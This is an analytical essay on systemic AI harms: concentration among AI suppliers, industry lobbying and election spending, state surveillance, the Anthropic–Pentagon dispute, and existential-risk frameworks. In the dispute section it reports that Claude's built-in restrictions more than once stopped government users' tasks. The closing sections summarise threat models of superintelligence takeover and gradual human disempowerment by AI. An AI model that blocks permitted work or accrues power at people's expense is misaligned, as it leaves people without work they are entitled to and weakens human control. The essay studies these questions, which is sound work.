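Customers may stay with a supplier because leaving is expensive. Suppose a company would have to spend $300,000 rewriting and testing its software to move to another model. If it expects to keep the new model for three years, its current supplier can charge up to $100,000 a year more than a rival without losing the sale. If it expects to switch again after six months, the rival would have to save it $300,000 in those six months. So when the best model changes often, even moderate switching costs can discourage customers from moving to it.

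In practice, many companies seem to find switching easy. Begeek's *OpenAI revient sur Anthropic chez les professionnels* (2026) describes Ramp data in which businesses moved between suppliers depending on performance, price and restrictions on data. Many businesses also pay both Anthropic and OpenAI. In October 2026, 44.8% of businesses in Kharazian's data paid Anthropic and 40.6% paid OpenAI, but only 56.8% paid for any AI. So at least 28.6% (44.8 + 40.6 − 56.8) paid both, which is at least half of the businesses that paid for AI.

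Agents could make it harder to switch suppliers. A company that only sends questions to a model can redirect them to another supplier, but one that has built its agents with a supplier's tools may have to rebuild them. In Marshall's survey, 69% of the companies that used OpenAI's agent platform had made it their main one, compared with 38% for Anthropic's. This could be because OpenAI's customers are tied to it or because they prefer it.

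AI Now describes another kind of lock-in, in which cloud companies automatically add AI features to office software that businesses already use, and then raise the price. A business might have rejected the AI if it were sold separately, but replacing its email and document software is much harder.

### Lobbying and election spending

Companies can turn market power into political power by spending some of their profits on influencing the government. Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026) reports that Washington lobbyists earned a record of almost $130 million from work on AI in 2025. In the first three months of 2026, 11 leading technology companies spent $20 million on lobbying, including $7.1 million by Meta, according to Fortune (2026). Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent more on lobbying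 in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, and that it lobbied on subjects including export controls and safety standards.

AI companies, their leaders and their investors also gave more than $180 million to political groups before the 2026 midterm elections, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). That is a large sum for a political campaign, but only about 0.1% of what businesses now spend on AI in a year. Campaign Legal Center argues that companies tend to get the policies they pay for while the public's concerns "take a back seat".

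The donors did not all want the same policies. Much of the money went to two networks of super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state laws, while Public First wants stronger safeguards (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Leading the Future's donors include OpenAI's president and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and Public First has significant backing from Anthropic.

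Their largest contest was a Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written a state law on AI safety, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Bores lost to another candidate who campaigned on AI safety. In the general election, Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". On the same day, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballots. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

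These defeats are good evidence that the industry cannot simply buy elections, at least on subjects voters care about, but weaker evidence about its influence over legislation. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found that only 5% of the networks' direct spending went to contested races in the general election. Much of the rest of Leading the Future's general-election spending went to safe seats, where money hardly affects who wins but may make the winner more willing to listen. Lobbyists also work on technical rules that few voters hear about. A legislator who saw millions of dollars spent against Bores might be more cautious, even though the money did not help an opponent of regulation win.

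Companies can gain political power without spending anything on politics if a government comes to depend on them. A government that thinks its economy or its success in competing with China depends on a few AI companies will hesitate to fine them or break them up. AI Now argues that the industry encourages this by presenting itself as too big to fail and by using the race with China to avoid scrutiny.

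### Regulatory capture and the White House accord

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator serves the industry it is supposed to control. It can produce strict rules as well as weak ones, because an established company may welcome rules that its smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. An annual safety audit that costs $5 million would take 0.05% of the revenue of a company that earns $10 billion a year and half the revenue of one that earns $10 million. This is one reason Narayanan and Kapoor oppose licences for powerful models. A government can reduce the problem by exempting small companies, but one of them might then build something dangerous.

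Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* describes a related dispute. AI companies have asked for more safety regulation and also for exemptions from antitrust law, so that they can agree to limit AI development. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which helps enforce that law, doubts their sincerity. An agreement among the leading companies to delay their next models might reduce the danger of a race, but it could also let each company keep selling its current model without worrying that a rival would release a better one.

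The main arrangement between the companies and the US government is currently voluntary. It is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of commitments signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026. Under the White House's plan for carrying it out, which Reuters reported in December, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

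The companies accept only the duties they agree to and choose their own auditors, which a critic could see as regulatory capture. But an industry that fully controlled its regulator would not need to accept auditors at all. Companies also hire their own financial auditors, and that works tolerably well because the law requires the audits and punishes fraud. Whether the accord restrains companies will depend on what happens to those that break their commitments.

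### Whether rivalry prevents entrenchment

The leading AI companies compete hard. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models, ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first on October 28, 2026, but three weeks later it ranked models from Anthropic and OpenAI above Google's latest release. The best open-weight models are only months behind. 岳 reports that a partner at Menlo said leading models are extremely hard to build, which gives the top companies a huge advantage, but that none of them has a permanent lead.

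Prices have also fallen. In Kharazian's data, the average price per million tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, fell by 21% in a month. The average price of open-weight models fell by about two-thirds in a year, to $0.13 per million tokens, while closed models averaged about $0.70.

Prices can fall even when competition is weak, because a monopolist also lowers its price when its costs fall. Suppose the number of units customers buy is 10 minus the price in dollars. A monopolist makes the most profit by charging (10 + c) / 2, where c is the cost of a unit. If the cost falls from $4 to $2, the monopolist's price falls from $7 to $6, but its profit on each unit rises from $3 to $4. Under strong competition, the price would have fallen from about $4 to about $2. Researchers would need to know the companies' costs to tell the two cases apart. An average price can also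 fall because customers switch to cheaper models. Still, the large price gap between open and closed models suggests that anyone who doesn't need the best model has a cheap alternative.

Rivalry among the leaders also does not show whether outsiders can join them. In cloud computing, Amazon lost three percentage points of market share in the year to the third quarter of 2026, and Google gained three. But the combined share of Amazon, Microsoft and Google fell only from 62% to 61%, while the market grew by 55%.

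The evidence that power is entrenched among AI model companies is mixed. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together received 69% of business spending on AI in 2026, up from 50% a year earlier. AI Now observed in 2025 that the main companies had barely changed in two years, and its list included all three. But Chinese companies not on that list now dominate the open-weight market. SpaceXAI's share of paying businesses in the Ramp data also rose from 4.1% to 6.3% in one month, though it is not a typical newcomer because it has its own enormous supply of computing power.

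Rivalry within a small group of companies may benefit customers, because each company has to offer good prices, but it does less to reduce the political danger. Five companies that compete for customers can still lobby together against a law that would cost them all money, and a government that depends on all five is only slightly freer than one that depends on a single company. Disagreement between the companies over regulation helps more, because a government can more easily resist a divided industry. The two super PAC networks, for example, spent much of their money against each other.

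The current leaders have also not led for long enough to be called entrenched. Businesses spent only $1.7 billion on generative AI in 2023, about a hundredth of what they spend now, and market shares in such a young industry can change quickly. But if people wait until entrenchment is obvious, undoing it may take a long time. AI Now cites the US government's successful case against Google's search monopoly as a major victory, but by the time the judge ruled in August 2024, Google had dominated search for well over a decade.

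### AI Now's case against the industry

Beyond high prices, AI Now objects that AI is mainly a way for large technology companies to gain power, whether or not the technology works well. It argues that researchers came to believe bigger models are better partly because this belief suits the companies with the most computers, data and skilled staff. When larger models began to produce clear gains around 2012, those companies hired much of the available talent and came to dominate the leading research conferences. AI Now thinks people should ask whether OpenAI's "unaccountable power" is good for society rather than whether ChatGPT is useful.

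AI Now shares Narayanan and Kapoor's worry about corporate power but proposes a different remedy. They want more competition, more open models and wider use of AI, while AI Now wants to reject the industry's present course altogether. It would still object if ten companies competed to sell tools that employers and governments use on people who cannot refuse.

AI Now also describes the industry's power as inflated and "poised for disruption", because AI companies were losing money on every user. It claimed in 2025 that no profitable uses of AI existed or were on the horizon. That forecast now looks wrong, because business spending on AI rose from $33 billion to $177 billion over the following year, although OpenAI still makes large losses. The claim that the companies are in a bubble is also in some tension with the claim that they are entrenched. AI Now answers that Amazon, Microsoft and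 Google profit from building data centres even if demand for AI disappoints, so a crash could ruin the newer companies and leave the older ones stronger.

Defenders of large companies reply that scale lowers costs. If four companies each spend $10 billion on similar models, society pays $40 billion for something that one company might have provided for $10 billion. Large companies can spread that cost over many customers and charge each one less. Menlo argues that the leaders' growth has not come at everyone else's expense. It estimates that 55% of AI spending is new rather than taken from existing budgets for software or staff, and that sales of coding tools from companies other than the leading labs nearly tripled in a year.

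This reply works best against the claim that size is harmful in itself. It does not show that the savings reach customers, because a company without serious rivals can keep them as profit. It also does not answer the political objection, since a company can offer cheap, useful products and still have too much influence over the laws that govern it. Electricity networks have large economies of scale too, and governments usually respond by regulating their prices.

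### How severe the harm is said to be

People who warn about concentrated power disagree widely about how bad it is:

| Source | The harm | Claimed severity |
|---|---|---|
| Department of Justice | Mergers that weaken competition | A presumption that companies can rebut in each case |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Concentration of power, as one of eleven systemic harms | Extremely serious, but unlikely to be existential |
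| Campaign Legal Center | Wealthy donors drowning out ordinary voters | Unlimited political spending has already made American democracy a plutocracy |
| AI Now Institute | Technology companies reshaping society in their own interest | The unravelling of core social, political and economic structures |

The evidence for the more limited economic claim is strong, because business spending on AI models is highly concentrated by US regulators' standard. Campaign Legal Center shows that the industry spends heavily on politics, but the 2026 elections are a poor example of wealthy donors drowning out voters. AI Now's claim is the hardest to test, because it covers workplaces, schools, energy and public services, and much of the damage it describes depends on how employers and officials use AI, not on how many companies sell it.

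## Entrenched state power

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor list democratic backsliding, mass surveillance and "enabling authoritarianism" as systemic harms, but do not explain how AI would produce them. Democratic backsliding is the gradual weakening of elections, courts and other limits on people in power, usually by elected leaders.

Warnings about AI and state power often combine three claims:

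- AI makes surveillance cheaper.
- AI lets rulers depend less on the cooperation of officials and soldiers.
- AI helps elected leaders weaken the checks on them.

A state is capable if it can do what it sets out to do, and accountable if it has to justify its actions to judges and voters, who can stop it. A tax office that uses AI to find hidden income becomes more capable, and it remains accountable if taxpayers can see the evidence against them and appeal. If the office uses the same software to audit the president's critics, and nobody outside can learn how it chose them, the state becomes less accountable, even if the software works badly.

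### Cheaper surveillance

Cameras and phone taps record far more than officers can watch or listen to, so governments have had to choose their targets. Software that recognizes faces or reads messages largely removes this limit.

Suppose an agency wants to read the messages of a million people. If each officer can follow 50 people and costs $50,000 a year, the agency needs 20,000 officers and $1 billion a year. If software does the first reading for $10 a person and 200 officers check what it flags, the agency spends $10 million on software and $10 million on officers. The total of $20 million is low enough that the agency hardly needs to choose whom to watch.

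Laws may also protect people less than before, because legislators wrote many of them when watching everyone was impractical. A rule that lets police observe a public street allows far more surveillance when software recognizes every face on every corner than when one officer stands on a corner.

Cheaper surveillance makes a state more capable, and the state can use the same tools to find a kidnapped child or a dissident. Whether those tools also make it less accountable depends on who can inspect their use and punish abuse.

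### Fewer people who can refuse

Rulers need police, clerks and soldiers to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse, leak or work slowly. Suppose a crackdown needs 20 units and each has a 90% chance of obeying. If they decide independently, the chance that all obey is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If software takes over most of the work and the ruler needs only three units, the chance rises to 0.9³, or about 73%. Real units influence one another, so these figures only illustrate the direction of the change.

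Autonomous weapons take the argument furthest, because a weapon that chooses and attacks targets by itself has no conscience to appeal to.

There is little direct evidence for this claim. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), a study of facial recognition in China, found that local police forces hired fewer people after buying the technology, and that more of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. This fits the claim, but any labour-saving tool might have the same effect, and the study did not measure whether officers had become less able to resist orders.

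A ruler who needs fewer officers may also need more engineers and suppliers, who can refuse too.

### Weaker checks on elected leaders

AI could help elected leaders who want to escape control. Such leaders rarely abolish courts or the press outright, but they can replace independent officials with loyal ones, punish critics and act faster than judges can respond. Officials are easier to fire when software does part of their work. AI can also search years of records for something to use against a critic, and produce so many decisions that courts cannot keep up.

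Suppose an agency uses software to cancel 10,000 people's benefits in a day. If every person appeals and each case takes one hour, one judge working 2,000 hours a year needs five years to hear them all. The right to appeal still exists, but many people whose benefits were cancelled by mistake will go without them for years.

In these examples, the leader has already decided to weaken a check on their power, and AI makes that easier. This matches Narayanan and Kapoor's description of AI as an amplifier, and it means the same software could be fairly harmless under a leader who respects the courts.

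### Facial recognition and unrest in China

Beraja and colleagues tested whether AI helps an authoritarian government control its population, and whether the government's demand for the technology helps the AI industry. They combined news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 with a database of almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. They identified 7,837 companies that made facial-recognition AI, and 28,023 contracts between such companies and police or other public security agencies.

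They first asked whether local governments buy the technology in response to unrest. Comparing each prefecture, a unit of local government, with itself over time, they estimated

AI purchases next quarter = β × unrest this quarter + controls

The controls remove fixed differences between prefectures and nationwide changes. The estimate of β was about 0.20, so when unrest rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much it usually varies), purchases rose by about 0.20 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases were only slightly higher than usual before the unrest, which suggests that the police were reacting to it.

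A third factor, such as a change in the local economy, could still have caused both the unrest and the purchases. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather as what economists call an instrument. They took 18 weather measurements and used an algorithm to find the combinations that best predicted unrest, such as thunder in a prefecture on a day of unrest elsewhere in China. The police have no obvious reason to buy facial recognition because of thunder itself, so if purchases rise after unrest that the weather helped to predict, the unrest probably caused them. This method gave an estimate between 0.35 and 0.38.

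Measuring whether the technology worked was harder. Places with more unrest buy more AI, so a simple comparison could make it look as though AI causes protests. Beraja and colleagues instead asked whether weather that favours unrest had less effect where the police already owned more AI. With everything in standard deviations from the average, their main estimate was

effect of favourable weather on unrest = 0.92 − 0.23 × AI the police already own

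The effect is 0.92 in a prefecture with an average amount of police AI and 0.69, a quarter smaller, in one with one standard deviation more.

| Change of one standard deviation | Estimated result |
|---|---|
| More unrest | Police buy 0.20 standard deviations more facial-recognition AI (0.35 to 0.38 using the weather) |
| More unrest | Police buy 0.42 to 0.44 standard deviations more high-resolution cameras (0.56 to 0.60 using the weather) |
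| More police AI already in place | Favourable weather has about a quarter less effect on unrest |
| More police AI and cameras already in place together | Favourable weather has less than half as much effect |
| More cameras alone | No effective reduction in unrest |
| More AI at other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools | No significant reduction |

The last row is a check on whether well-run local governments just had both more technology and less unrest. If so, AI in hospitals and schools should have shown the same pattern as police AI, but it did not. Past unrest and local politicians' chances of promotion did not explain the result either.

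Finally, the study followed companies after they won their first public security contract in a prefecture with recent unrest. Over two years, they produced about 10 more software products than expected, an increase of 49%, and about five of those were for commercial customers. The companies also became three times as likely to start exporting. Beraja and colleagues suggest that the contracts gave the companies money and access to government data. They call the resulting cycle, in which AI strengthens the regime and the regime's purchases improve AI, an "AI-tocracy".

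### What the Chinese estimates leave open

The evidence that unrest leads to purchases is stronger than the evidence that the purchases suppress unrest. Unlike the weather, the amount of AI that police own does not vary by chance, so prefectures with a lot of it may differ from others in ways the study did not measure. The main estimate of suppression is statistically significant only at the 10% level, though it reaches the usual 5% level when the researchers adjust for population.

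The estimates also do not show that police AI reduced unrest overall. It seems to have reduced unrest mainly when conditions made unrest likely, and it made almost no difference in average weather. Prefectures with more AI and cameras together had more unrest in average weather, perhaps because prefectures prone to unrest buy more equipment.

Censorship may have kept some unrest out of the news reports, but it probably does not explain the pattern, because Beraja and colleagues found similar results for protests, demands and threats, which differ in political sensitivity. Their main analysis leaves out contracts signed by provincial governments. These made up almost 40% of the public security AI contracts in Xinjiang, a region with intensive surveillance.

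The researchers do not think China owes its political stability mainly to AI. China was also authoritarian long before it had facial recognition, so the study concerns how an authoritarian regime keeps power and cannot show whether AI makes a democracy less democratic.

### AI in the US government

The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which President Trump created in January 2025 to cut federal spending, used AI for work that previously needed experienced officials. Narayanan and Kapoor write that this included "many dubious applications" but describe none. ProPublica reported one in June 2025, a program that a DOGE engineer had written to identify contracts the Department of Veterans Affairs could cancel. The program misread many of them, valuing more than a thousand at $34 million each when some were worth as little as $35,000. The engineer told ProPublica that nobody should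 simply follow its recommendations.

If anything, the program made the state less competent. It is relevant to accountability because it let a small group of newcomers judge thousands of contracts without relying on the staff who understood them.

Immigration enforcement is closer to the mass surveillance that people fear. In April 2025, Immigration and Customs Enforcement agreed to pay the software company Palantir about $30 million for ImmigrationOS, a system to help the agency choose whom to deport and track who had left the country. The contract shows what the agency wanted the system to do, but contains little information about how accurate it is or whether people can challenge its results.

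Facial recognition in American policing has produced clearer harm to individuals. The Washington Post reported in January 2025 that police had wrongly arrested at least eight Americans after the software misidentified them. Some police departments had treated a match as enough for an arrest and skipped steps such as checking alibis. These arrests show that police can trust the software too much, but eight known cases in a country of more than 300 million people are not evidence of democratic backsliding.

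### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In the best-documented American case, Anthropic feared that its Claude models might make surveillance possible. US defence and intelligence agencies have used the models since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

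According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the department demanded in autumn 2025 that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on domestic surveillance and autonomous killing. It argued that AI allows kinds of domestic surveillance that legislators did not foresee when they wrote the current laws, and that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing.

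On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he said, the department would label the company a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to declare it essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On February 27, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the label and forbade defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military.

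Anthropic brought two lawsuits because the department had relied on two different laws. They had opposite results:

| | District court in California | Appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| **Date** | August 27, 2026 | September 25, 2026 |
| **Result** | For Anthropic on most claims | For the government, by two votes to one |
| **Reason for the government's actions** | To punish Anthropic for criticizing it | Anthropic refused a contract term the department considered essential |
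| **Legal procedure** | Anthropic should have had a chance to respond beforehand | Anthropic received prompt notice and a fair chance to respond |
| **Risk to national security** | Anthropic did not meet the law's definition of a supply chain risk | The department had "ample support" for its conclusion |

The courts also differed on how far Anthropic could interfere with military work. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the disputed limits existed only in the contract, and that Anthropic could neither enforce them through the software nor see directly how the department used Claude. The appeals court stressed that Anthropic builds restrictions into its models, and that these had more than once stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). One such incident,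 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, involved the commercial version of Claude, and the district court found no sign that the agency was unhappy with how Anthropic resolved it.

At a hearing in May, two of the appeals judges suggested that AI's unpredictability was itself a reason for concern, Bloomberg Government reported in *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But that worry applies to every AI supplier, and in the California case the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other models whose workings are hard to inspect.

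On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

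### Whether a supplier should be able to refuse

Neither ruling found that the department had used Claude for mass surveillance of Americans. But the dispute shows that a supplier's refusal can be a weak check. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other suppliers who would never claim a veto, and he had already ordered the department to put an "any lawful use" clause in all its AI contracts. One company's refusal therefore has little effect unless its main rivals also refuse.

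It is also unclear whether a company should have this power. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government in court, argues that a supplier should not keep "a private veto over lawful operations". Voters can remove a president but not the head of a technology company. A company that could stop surveillance it disliked could also stop a military operation that an elected government had good reasons to carry out.

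But the government could have avoided such a veto without punishing Anthropic. When the California judge, Rita Lin, first blocked the ban in March, she wrote that the department "could just stop using Claude" (quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*). Anthropic accepted that the department could choose another supplier and had offered to help it switch.

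If Lin is right about the government's motives, officials used their power against a critic, which is a familiar part of democratic backsliding. The dispute was about AI, but the government relied on its purchasing power and supply chain laws, which it could also have used against a maker of aircraft parts.

### Whether AI causes democratic decline

Democracy was declining before generative AI. Freedom House, an American organization that rates political rights and civil liberties, has recorded a decline in global freedom every year since 2006. Hugo Chávez in Venezuela and Viktor Orbán in Hungary brought courts and much of the media under their influence without generative AI. To blame AI for a country's decline, a researcher would have to show that it was faster or deeper than these older causes would explain.

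Another objection is that surveillance tools often work poorly. Suppose 100 people in a population of a million are planning violence. Software that detects 99% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else will produce 99 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones, so more than 99% of the people it flags are innocent. These errors are a serious obstacle for police who have to convince a judge, but less of an obstacle for a government that can detain people without evidence. Even inaccurate surveillance may also frighten people into staying at home.

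AI can also help citizens. Journalists can use it to search thousands of leaked documents, and people who cannot afford a lawyer can use it to draft an appeal. If AI halved the time judges need per case, the five-year backlog in the benefits example would shrink to two and a half years. Beraja and colleagues cite research showing that social media helped protest movements in many countries, so new technology does not always favour the state. But better AI models do not give citizens the government's camera footage, tax records or power to arrest.

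Views differ on how severe these harms could be. Narayanan and Kapoor consider them extremely serious but unlikely to be existential. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned of "AI-enabled totalitarianism" in a January 2026 essay, which the district court quotes. Beraja and colleagues say that an entrenched autocracy and a strong AI industry could support each other in a stable state, but that this outcome is not inevitable.

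In China, AI has probably helped local authorities contain unrest when conditions favoured it. In the United States, officials have used AI to carry out policies they had already chosen, and the cases do not show that they would have behaved differently without it. AI could still contribute to serious harm, since a leader who would otherwise have failed for lack of loyal staff or information might succeed with it. No study described here has tested this in a democracy.

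### When governments adopt AI too slowly

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not respond by avoiding AI, because if they move too slowly, private companies may take over basic public functions and perform them with less accountability. Tax and welfare rules are so complicated that people already ask chatbots for help, and governments are far behind in offering this help themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the legal scholar Nicholas Bagley, who calls officials' attachment to formal safeguards a "procedure fetish" and argues that incompetent agencies lose the legitimacy those safeguards are supposed to protect.

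If a commercial chatbot wrongly tells thousands of people that they do not qualify for a benefit, and they never apply, they have no official refusal to appeal. Voters could at least hold a minister responsible if a government chatbot made the same mistake, and the law might entitle the people it misled to a correction.

But faster adoption might not make governments less dependent on private firms, because they buy much of their AI from companies, including Anthropic and Palantir. To keep public functions accountable, governments would also need contracts that let auditors and courts examine the systems, and staff who can test them.

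This advice also conflicts with the worry about backsliding, because the procedures that delay a useful welfare chatbot may delay an unlawful surveillance programme too. A government could speed up approval for low-risk services and keep it strict for policing, but an administration that wanted to escape scrutiny would then have reason to classify its surveillance tools as low-risk.

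## How the harms combine and whether they could be existential

In one sentence of their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor call systemic risks "unlikely to be existential" but "still extremely serious". They treat the harms as a group and do not discuss how one harm might worsen another.

A risk can be existential without threatening anyone's life. Permanent rule of the world by a few people would qualify even if everyone were well fed. Whether inequality or concentrated power could be existential therefore depends largely on whether people could ever reverse them.

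### What the verdict leaves unmeasured

"Unlikely" could mean a 1% chance or a 20% chance, and a sensible government would respond very differently to the two. Narayanan and Kapoor decline to give a number because they think probabilities of AI risks have no sound basis. They point out that forecasters' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude, and that how bad extinction would be depends on moral views, such as how much future people count. These are good reasons to distrust a precise figure, but "unlikely" is also a judgement about probability and has no firmer basis.

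"Extremely serious" has no scale either. A generation of stagnant wages and a century of dictatorship would both fit the phrase.

The essay's scope is also limited. Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they see as the median outcome, while an existential catastrophe would probably be an extreme one. They exclude military AI, and they do not try to predict what will follow the world of advanced AI they describe. They say that would be like predicting electricity or computers at the start of the Industrial Revolution. Someone could accept their account of the next few decades and still worry about the decades after that.

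### A loop from unequal gains to political power

The harms could reinforce one another. If the owners of AI companies gain more than everyone else, they can spend some of their gains on politics. They might use their influence to weaken taxes and oversight, which would increase their gains further. People who trust neither the news nor each other would find it harder to organize against the owners.

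How bad this gets depends on how much each trip round the loop adds. Suppose AI raises inequality by one unit, and each unit leads to a further g units after voters, courts and journalists have done what they can to correct it. If g is less than 1, the total rise is

1 + g + g² + g³ + … = 1 / (1 − g)

If g is 0.5, the loop doubles the original harm, and if g is 0.9, it multiplies the harm by ten. Both cases fit Narayanan and Kapoor's verdict, because the harm eventually stops growing. If g is 1 or more, inequality keeps rising until something breaks the loop, and the harm could be existential if nothing does. Nobody has measured g, and the evidence is much better for some parts of the loop than for others.

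There is good evidence that wealth and political power are correlated. Fortune (2026) reports an Oxfam estimate that billionaires are 4,000 times more likely to hold office than less wealthy people. But some leaders become rich through their office, and the figure covers all billionaires, not just those who profit from AI. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026) argues that AI's need for computing power has concentrated capital and given technology companies a stronger interest in regulatory capture. This doesn't prove that they have succeeded in capturing regulators.

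The US midterm campaign showed that AI money can fail in politics. According to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026), Leading the Future, the super PAC that opposes strict AI regulation, began with more than $100 million but reported no new donations in the third quarter of 2026. By then, groups that favour safety rules, including the Anthropic-backed Public First, had become a major source of campaign money.

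It is harder to show that such influence has weakened oversight. Görgen (2026), in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*, complains that the White House accord leaves audits to the companies' own boards and names no public authority to receive reports or impose sanctions. The companies did get light rules, but the Trump administration might have preferred them anyway. The claim that AI money will weaken redistribution is plausible but mostly speculative. The best-known AI campaigns of 2026 were about safety rules and data centres, not taxes or welfare.

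The claim that low trust stops people from correcting the harms of AI has the least support. Trust is low in many countries, but that does not show it has this effect. Distrust can also help, since people who distrust AI companies have more reason to demand regulation.

AI might also make correction easier. In *AI and democracy*, Page (2026) suggests that citizens could use AI agents to check politicians' claims against evidence and their past statements. But a fact-check only helps people who trust the person or AI that did it. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Disruptive Politics of AI* (2026) describes AI as a crucial tool of repression, but adds that it helps activists organize and makes it harder for autocrats to hide corruption.

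Weakening one step of the loop might be enough to limit the harm. Suppose money leads to influence, influence to weaker rules, and weaker rules to larger gains, and each step passes on 80% of the effect. Then g, the fraction of the effect that remains after one pass through the loop, is 0.8³, or about 0.51, and the loop roughly doubles the original harm. If limits on political donations reduced the first step to 20%, g would fall to about 0.13 and the loop would add only about 15% to the original harm.

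### Decisive and accumulative risk

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes decisive from accumulative risks to explain how ordinary harms might add up to a catastrophe. A decisive risk is that an abrupt event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence, causes extinction or an unrecoverable decline. An accumulative risk is that smaller disruptions weaken society over time, until a further shock causes a collapse it cannot recover from. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, in which each emission seems minor but the total may do irreversible damage.

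Kasirzadeh illustrates accumulative risk with a scenario set in 2040, the "perfect storm MISTER". MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilization, and rights infringement. In it, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Companies resist the taxes that would pay for a universal basic income. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts crash already unstable markets, years of disinformation make it harder to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

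This is a thought experiment, and its figures are not forecasts. Kasirzadeh also doesn't specify where the critical thresholds lie, so nobody can yet use the theory to judge how close a society is to collapse. One objection is that civilizations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, citing the COVID-19 pandemic. The pandemic does show how fast a crisis can spread, but economies recovered, so it is a poor example of irreversible collapse.

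Narayanan and Kapoor say that the shift in focus they recommend roughly matches Kasirzadeh's distinction. But they think Kasirzadeh relies too much on threat actors such as cyberattackers, whereas they worry about the ordinary course of capitalism. They also doubt that the accumulated harm would be existential.

The disagreement about attackers is smaller than it seems. Kasirzadeh's definition requires only a triggering event, such as a financial crash, and much of the damage in the scenario comes before the cyberattack. Kapoor and Narayanan have also since called AI-enabled cyberattacks an urgent risk. The disagreement about severity is larger, and depends on whether a society weakened by many small harms can still recover.

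### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that AI could cause an existential catastrophe without an attacker, a sudden collapse or an AI system that seeks power. In their view, economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy. These systems also depend on human work and thought, which limits how badly they can fail people. If AI supplies that work and thought instead, both kinds of influence weaken.

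Governments, for example, need citizens to run the economy, pay taxes and serve in the army. Kulveit and colleagues cite the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that this need was a key reason states became more responsive to their people. A government that got most of its revenue from taxes on AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens. If a general strike halved people's earnings, a government that relied on taxes on those earnings for 80% of its revenue would lose 40% of its income. A government that relied on them for 10% would lose only 5%, and could wait for the strikers to give up.

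Countries that depend on oil revenue are a rough comparison. Many are undemocratic, which supports the argument. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so established institutions can survive for decades after a government finds another source of income.

Kulveit and colleagues describe two outcomes. In the milder one, relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today, but AI systems make more and more of the economic decisions and labour's share of income falls towards zero. In the more extreme one, absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems outcompete them for land, energy and raw materials. Kulveit and colleagues consider even the milder outcome an enormous loss, because humanity could no longer direct resources to the ends it chose.

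*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes the extreme outcome as a chain of events in which AI becomes more capable, its use spreads, people lose their jobs, and they can no longer afford to survive. The paper concludes that much of the protection must come from managing how society adopts AI and from meeting people's needs. Narayanan and Kapoor, who are much less pessimistic, also want stronger social safety nets and a wider distribution of AI's benefits.

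Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people would notice what was happening and stop it, because a problem in one part of society can spread to the others. For example, a government might try to protect jobs, but companies that profit from replacing workers could use the money to change policy and public opinion. They fear that the loop's g could exceed 1. They say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing this.

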